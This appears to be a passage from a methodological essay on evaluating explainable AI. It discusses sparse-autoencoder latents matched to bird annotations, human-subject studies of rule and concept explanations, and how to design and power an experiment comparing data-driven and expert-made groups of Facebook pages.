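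A latent can match an attribute by accident, for example because it responds to a species that usually has a striped breast. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to change one attribute in a photograph while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same. If the latents matched to "spotted breast" represent spots, they should become active when the generator adds spots to a plain bird. In one type of SAE, the F1 match kept improving as the number of latents rose to 2,048, but performance on the edited photographs peaked early and then fell sharply. Many of the better matches in the larger SAEs were apparently accidental.

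Both measures also distinguished a trained SAE from an untrained one, whose latents are random, while some other scores did not. On the untrained SAE, the F1 match was clearly lower and the result on edited photographs was almost zero, but the monosemanticity score hardly changed. A score that is similar for trained and untrained SAEs is poor evidence that people could understand the latents of either.

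The main objection to using annotations is that a feature can score well only if somebody has already labelled its concept. Chiaburu and colleagues make this point about Network Dissection, a 2017 method that also compared neurons with a fixed set of labels. Klotz and colleagues accept a version of it, writing that the quality and detail of the annotations limit the quality of the matching. The latents for vanishing points and for the space between two objects would match nothing in a list of bird attributes, although people can learn to recognise what they respond to. A latent whose concept has no name yet would also go unmatched.

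This is more serious because the score is an average over attributes, so a latent that matches no attribute doesn't affect it. The largest SAEs in the study have 4,096 latents. Even if each of the 312 attributes had three latents to itself, that would account for only 936 of them, and the other 3,160 could be clear or nonsense without changing the score. The score therefore measures how many of the labelled concepts one can find in an SAE, but not how many of its latents a person could understand.

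Even for the concepts they cover, annotations can't entirely replace a human reader. The score shows that a latent and a label pick out the same photographs, but nobody has checked that a person who saw the latent's top examples would arrive at that label, or could apply it to a new bird. This may not matter much to a developer who wants to confirm that a model has learned a known attribute, but it matters more to one who is looking for mistakes. If a model had learned to recognise a species by the watermark of the photographer who took most of the species' pictures, the latent for the watermark would match no label, because the annotators were labelling birds.

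## Testing whether people understand explanations made of groups

Using an explanation rule takes more than recognising the groups in it. To apply the rule about "Female media", "Cooking" and "Interior Design", for example, a reader has to sort pages into the three groups, compare each group's share with its threshold, and combine the results. People could understand every group and still make mistakes with the rule. If they were given the shares, they could also apply it perfectly without understanding any of the groups.

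### Saying and showing

The easiest test is to ask people whether they understand an explanation, but people often believe they understand something until they have to use that understanding. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, after a 2002 study by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Participants rated how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, tried to write down how the devices work, and then rated their understanding lower.

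*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Siu and colleagues as evidence that experts can also greatly overestimate how well they understand explanation methods they helped to design. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which more confident people tended to perform worse, and one by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when misleading explanations hid the bias.

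Groups with familiar names may be especially likely to create this illusion. A reader who sees a group named "Cooking" has no reason to suspect that it contains a zoo and an audio brand. She would probably say she understands the rule, and she would find out otherwise only by trying to apply it.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, used three tasks to test people's understanding. In a forward simulation task with the Facebook rules, participants would see the rules and a user's likes, and say which gender the model will predict. In the verification task, they would also see a prediction and check whether it follows from the rules. In the counterfactual task, the researchers would change one input, for instance by adding ten likes for furniture shops, and ask whether the prediction changes.

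### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh and colleagues spent three months with a librarian searching Scopus, a database of scientific publications, for papers on explainable AI. They found 18,254, of which only 253 had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers read those 253, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original total, had tested an explanation on people.

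The true share is probably higher. The search looked for a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test" or "interview". "Study" wasn't on the list, so the search would miss an abstract that used only the common phrase "user study". It would also miss experiments described only in a paper's main text. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to just 7%. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences had evaluated explanations with users. So "under 1%" describes what a search of abstracts can find, and the real figure at leading conferences may be nearer 20%, which would still leave most explanations untested with users.

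Some of the 128 tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part. In many tests, the researchers only asked people whether they found the explanation explainable, or had them compare it with a clearly worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors.

### What a new concept costs the reader

In experiments by Lage and colleagues, participants did something close to reading rules about groups. They saw rules that a computer had supposedly learned about aliens' food preferences or about which medicines would help them. For example, a rule might be that if an alien is calm and the weather is rainy, it wants dairy or vegetables. Participants had to rely on the rules because nobody has expectations about aliens.

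In some versions, the rules used new concepts, each a short combination of conditions that occurred several times. The researchers either named each concept and defined it at the top, or wrote the combination out in full wherever it occurred. The table shows how much longer participants took to answer correctly when the researchers changed one thing.

| Change to the explanation | Extra time, food | Extra time, medicines |
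|---|---|---|
| One more concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| Concepts named and defined at the top instead of written out | 7.9 seconds | 13.0 seconds |
| One more line | 1.0 second | 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each line's conclusion | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 seconds (not significant) | 1.9 seconds (not significant) |

An extra concept added about as much time as five or six extra lines. This is another reason to doubt that the number of rules is a good proxy for comprehensibility, since two rule sets of equal length can differ a lot in how many concepts they contain.

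None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. However, the researchers told participants to prioritize accuracy over speed, so most of the difficulty would have shown up as slower answers. They also dropped everyone who failed the practice questions, which left 367 of the 900 people recruited. The result therefore holds for people who could already do the task fairly well.

The study probably also understates the problem for metafeatures. The aliens' concepts consisted of a few conditions, and participants could look up the definition at any time. The groups of Facebook pages are much larger, and a reader who sees only a name and perhaps 20 of the pages can't look up the rest. The difficulty that slowed participants in this study could therefore lead such a reader to make mistakes.

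Surprisingly, naming a concept slowed people down. An earlier version of the work, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), reported the same pattern, with differences of 15.3 seconds for food and 11.8 for medicines. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. Another possible reason is that participants had little chance to get used to a concept, because every question was about a different alien. Names might help somebody who reads the same rules every day.

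### When a new concept helps

In the family-tree experiment mentioned earlier, *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues studied concepts that a program invents to shorten its rules. With only "father" and "mother", defining a great-grandparent takes eight rules, one for each combination of three parents. If the program first invents the concept "parent", three rules are enough.

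The invented concept had the meaningless name "p1", so participants had to work out that it meant "parent". They saw rules that used this concept for half of the problems and rules without it for the other half. For each of four family relations, they answered seven questions, such as whether the relation holds between two particular people. The analysis covered 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, the programming language the rules were written in.

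Students understood the rules better when the invented concept made them much shorter. They also did better when they could say which familiar relation the rules described. The second result is a correlation, and students who are good at Prolog would probably do well at both. But in a pilot with 16 computer science students, about a third made notes on their question sheets, and some wrote a familiar name next to the meaningless one before answering any questions, presumably because they found it useful, since nobody had asked them to.

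Concepts slowed people down in the alien experiments but helped in this one, possibly because the concepts were different. Every student already knew what a parent was, and using that concept replaced a lot of text. The combinations in the alien rules matched no familiar idea and replaced only a few words. Metafeatures also replace a lot of text, but some match a familiar idea far better than others.

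In a follow-up experiment, participants couldn't learn an unfamiliar relation from examples on their own, but they could apply it correctly once they saw the definition that a learning program had produced. In later work, however, people given some machine-made theories did worse than people who had learned without help. Here too, participants had exact definitions, which readers of metafeatures don't have.

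Layout matters too. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, decision trees and rules for judging credit applications. People were most accurate with the tables and preferred them. If an experiment presented expert-made groups in a table and data-driven groups in a tree, it would therefore be hard to tell whether any difference in understanding came from the groups or the layout.

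### How many concepts people will accept

Explanations of image classifiers often add up weights for everyday concepts. In one example, a bed adds 4.2 to the score for "bedroom" and a coffee table subtracts 1.5. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how well people can use such explanations. They gave each of 125 crowdworkers one of four versions. Three versions had 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the fourth had no concepts but showed ten example images per category.

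People who saw concepts ticked the ones they could find in a photograph, and the computer added up their weights for each of four possible categories. The last row shows how often the category with the highest total matched the model's prediction. For the version with examples, it shows how often people picked the right category themselves.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
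|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 seconds | 27.5 seconds | 46.2 seconds | 11.6 seconds |
| Concepts in the photograph that people found | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Correct predictions | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which the explanation gives the right answer when a participant ticks exactly the concepts listed in the data set. The computer did all the arithmetic, so a participant who agreed with the data set about every concept would have scored 100%. The loss of more than a third therefore came from judging whether things like beds, sofas and bowls were in the picture. Everybody knows these words, but people can overlook a small bowl in the background or disagree with the annotator about what counts as an armchair. Deciding which Facebook pages belong in a group such as "Female media" is unlikely to be easier.

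People took more than twice as long with 32 concepts as with 8, but predicted correctly almost equally often. The small advantage over example images is uncertain because each version had only about 30 people, and their scores varied widely.

Participants then saw how many of the model's predictions each number of concepts explains correctly, and chose how many concepts they wanted. Sixteen was the most popular choice, at 33%, while 28% chose eight, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend staying under 32, while some existing methods use hundreds. This limit reflects how many concepts people will tolerate, not necessarily how many they can use, since participants predicted the model about as well with 32 concepts as with eight and nobody tried with 64. The largest tree Ramon and colleagues allow could contain 31 groups, just within the limit, and a reader needs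 at most five of them for any one prediction.

### Results that change with the task

Forward simulation makes people study the explanation, because they have no other way to get the answer. Someone making a decision can ignore the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues therefore call forward simulation a proxy task, meaning one that stands in for the real task. They ran two experiments to test whether results from proxy tasks carry over to real ones.

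Both experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of a meal's nutrients. The AI explained its judgements either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people saw how much fat the meal contained and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, people judged the meal themselves with the help of the AI's recommendation, and 65 of them saw explanations. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds.

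| | Predicting the AI | Judging the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that listed ingredients | 38% | 63% |
| Trusted the AI that listed ingredients more | 42% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |

For the first experiment, the last two rows refer to questions on which the explanation was wrong.

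People's preference reversed when the task changed. When they judged meals themselves, they preferred the lists of ingredients, although they were worse at noticing the AI's mistakes with these than with photographs of similar meals. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which the photographs could reveal at a glance. The result is more worrying for explanations made of groups because they resemble lists of named ingredients more than they resemble photographs. If the names sound sensible, readers may not check them against what is in front of them.

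Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from mental effort. Participants found the lists more demanding when they had to predict the AI. When they judged the meals, they could avoid that effort by accepting the recommendation. In a third study, 11 people judged meals while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Talking apparently made them pay attention to the explanations, so a standard way of observing users can change the result.

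People judged 46% of the meals correctly without the AI and 68% with its recommendations alone. Adding explanations raised this to 74%. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted every recommendation without reading the explanations would have done just as well.

The two tasks did agree on overall accuracy, which didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation in either task. Ratings aren't always misleading either. In the alien experiments, people mostly rated the rules as harder when they also took longer, although Lage and colleagues point out that crowdworkers who finish quickly earn more per hour and may like easy questions for that reason. It seems fair to use ratings as evidence of how much effort an explanation takes, but they are poor evidence that people will notice when a model is wrong.

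### An experiment on the Facebook groups

An obvious experiment would use the Facebook data of Ramon and colleagues to compare three sets of rules for the same model: one built from single pages, one from data-driven groups and one from expert-made groups. Each participant would read one set and predict the model's answer for several users. The rules should be fairly similar in length, because all three sets had their highest fidelity with trees five levels deep.

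The first difficulty is how to present a user to participants. If the screen shows "Interior Design: 12%", participants only have to check whether 12% is above the rule's threshold of 11%, and they would do as well if the group were called "Group A". To test whether participants understand the groups, researchers have to show the pages the user liked and let participants sort them into groups. The average user in these data has liked about 97 pages, which is a lot to sort. The computer could reduce the work by calculating each group's share from participants' choices, as it did with the weights for photographs.

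Scoring answers only by whether they match the model's predictions can mislead, because the three sets of rules don't match the model equally well. A participant who follows a set of rules perfectly will agree with the model exactly as often as those rules do, which is most often with data-driven groups. People would then appear to understand data-driven groups best, even if they understood all three sets perfectly. Researchers should therefore also check whether each answer is the one the rules give.

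The two scores could easily point in opposite directions. Write f for fidelity and a for the share of answers that follow the rules. If participants' mistakes have nothing to do with the rules' mistakes, then

share of answers that match the model = f × a + (1 − f) × (1 − a)

The second part is there because the model has only two possible answers, so a participant who misapplies a rule that is wrong about the model gives the model's answer by luck. The values of a in the next table are invented, based on the assumptions that looking for "Lou Reed" in a list of pages is easy and that data-driven groups are the hardest to apply.

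| Rules built from | Fidelity | Answers that follow the rules | Answers that match the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pages | 75.08% | 98% | 74.1% |
| Data-driven groups | 81.73% | 85% | 72.2% |
| Expert-made groups | 77.66% | 95% | 74.9% |

The groups with the highest fidelity now come last. If people made no mistakes with single pages, they would have to apply data-driven groups correctly about 90% of the time for those groups to be better. The photograph experiment suggests that it isn't safe to assume they would.

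Which score matters more depends on the question. Whether answers follow the rules is the more useful score for judging if people understand the groups. A Facebook user who wants to hide some of her likes so that the model can't guess her gender cares only about what the model guesses. A study could test this directly by letting participants choose ten likes to hide and then running the model on the rest. This would be closer to a real decision, and participants would be free to ignore the explanation.

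Ramaswamy and colleagues avoided the scoring problem by using only cases in which the explanation was right. Researchers could do the same here by choosing users for whom all three sets of rules agree with the model. But these users are probably the easy cases, and the experiment would no longer show how often a reader who follows the rules faithfully is misled. Researchers would also have to recalculate fidelity for the rules and users they choose, because the published figures are averages over five divisions of the data.

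### Other reasons for a difference

About 68% of users get the more common label, so a participant who always gives that answer scores within eight points of someone who applies the single-page rules perfectly. If participants saw equal numbers of users the model labels as men and as women, this strategy would score only 50%.

People can also guess gender from somebody's likes without any rules. A participant who sees several pages about interior design may answer "female" because of a stereotype and get it right. The experiment therefore needs a fourth set of participants who see only the likes. It should also include users for whom the rules go against the stereotype, because following the rules gives a different answer from guessing by stereotype only for those users.

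Another option is to hide what the model predicts and call the answers "type A" and "type B", much as Lage and colleagues used aliens. This would prevent people from guessing while still requiring them to use their knowledge of the world to sort pages, which is the part worth testing. But readers of a real explanation know what the model predicts, and their expectations affect how carefully they read, so both versions are worth running.

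Participants might also do badly with data-driven groups because an analyst named one of the groups poorly. Experts who independently named topics from tweets often chose different names, so it would be better to collect several names per group from people outside the project and assign these names to participants at random. Showing some participants only the top pages, without a name, would help test whether the names are useful.

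Participants have to be people who could understand the groups. The pages are ones that people in Flanders like, and an American crowdworker can't be expected to know that *Dagelijkse kost* is a cooking programme. If she fails to understand a group, that doesn't show whether Flemish readers would.

Removing careless participants can also distort the comparison. Suppose researchers drop everyone who fails practice questions that use the same rules as the experiment. If the data-driven groups are confusing, more of the people who see them will fail, and those who remain will be the most able. The groups would then look clearer than they are. Researchers could avoid this by asking practice questions about an unrelated set of rules before assigning anyone to a version.

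### How many people it would take

Suppose participants follow the rules 70% of the time with one kind of group and 80% with another. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists, and accept a 5% chance of finding one that doesn't. If everybody answers one question, the standard approximation for the number of people per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

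Testing three sets of rules and a fourth version without any would therefore take about 1,160 people in total. Comparing the three sets of rules with each other requires three tests, and correcting for this raises the number to roughly 390 per version. Smaller differences need far more people, about 1,500 per version for a difference as small as the one in fidelity between expert-made and data-driven groups (77.66% against 81.73%).

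Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because someone who has misunderstood a group will get many questions wrong for the same reason. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, asking each person 20 questions reduces the number needed from 290 to about 42. If the correlation is 0.3, about 97 people are needed.

Crowdworkers are available in such numbers, but experts usually aren't. Suh and colleagues found several papers that had tested explanations on only two or three experts, like the study of dementia rules with its two neurologists. Asking each neurologist a hundred questions would show precisely how those two respond, but not how a third would. A hospital with a dozen radiologists could collect more data by having each one read all the versions, in different orders. But a radiologist who has just learned what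 one set of groups means may read the next set differently.
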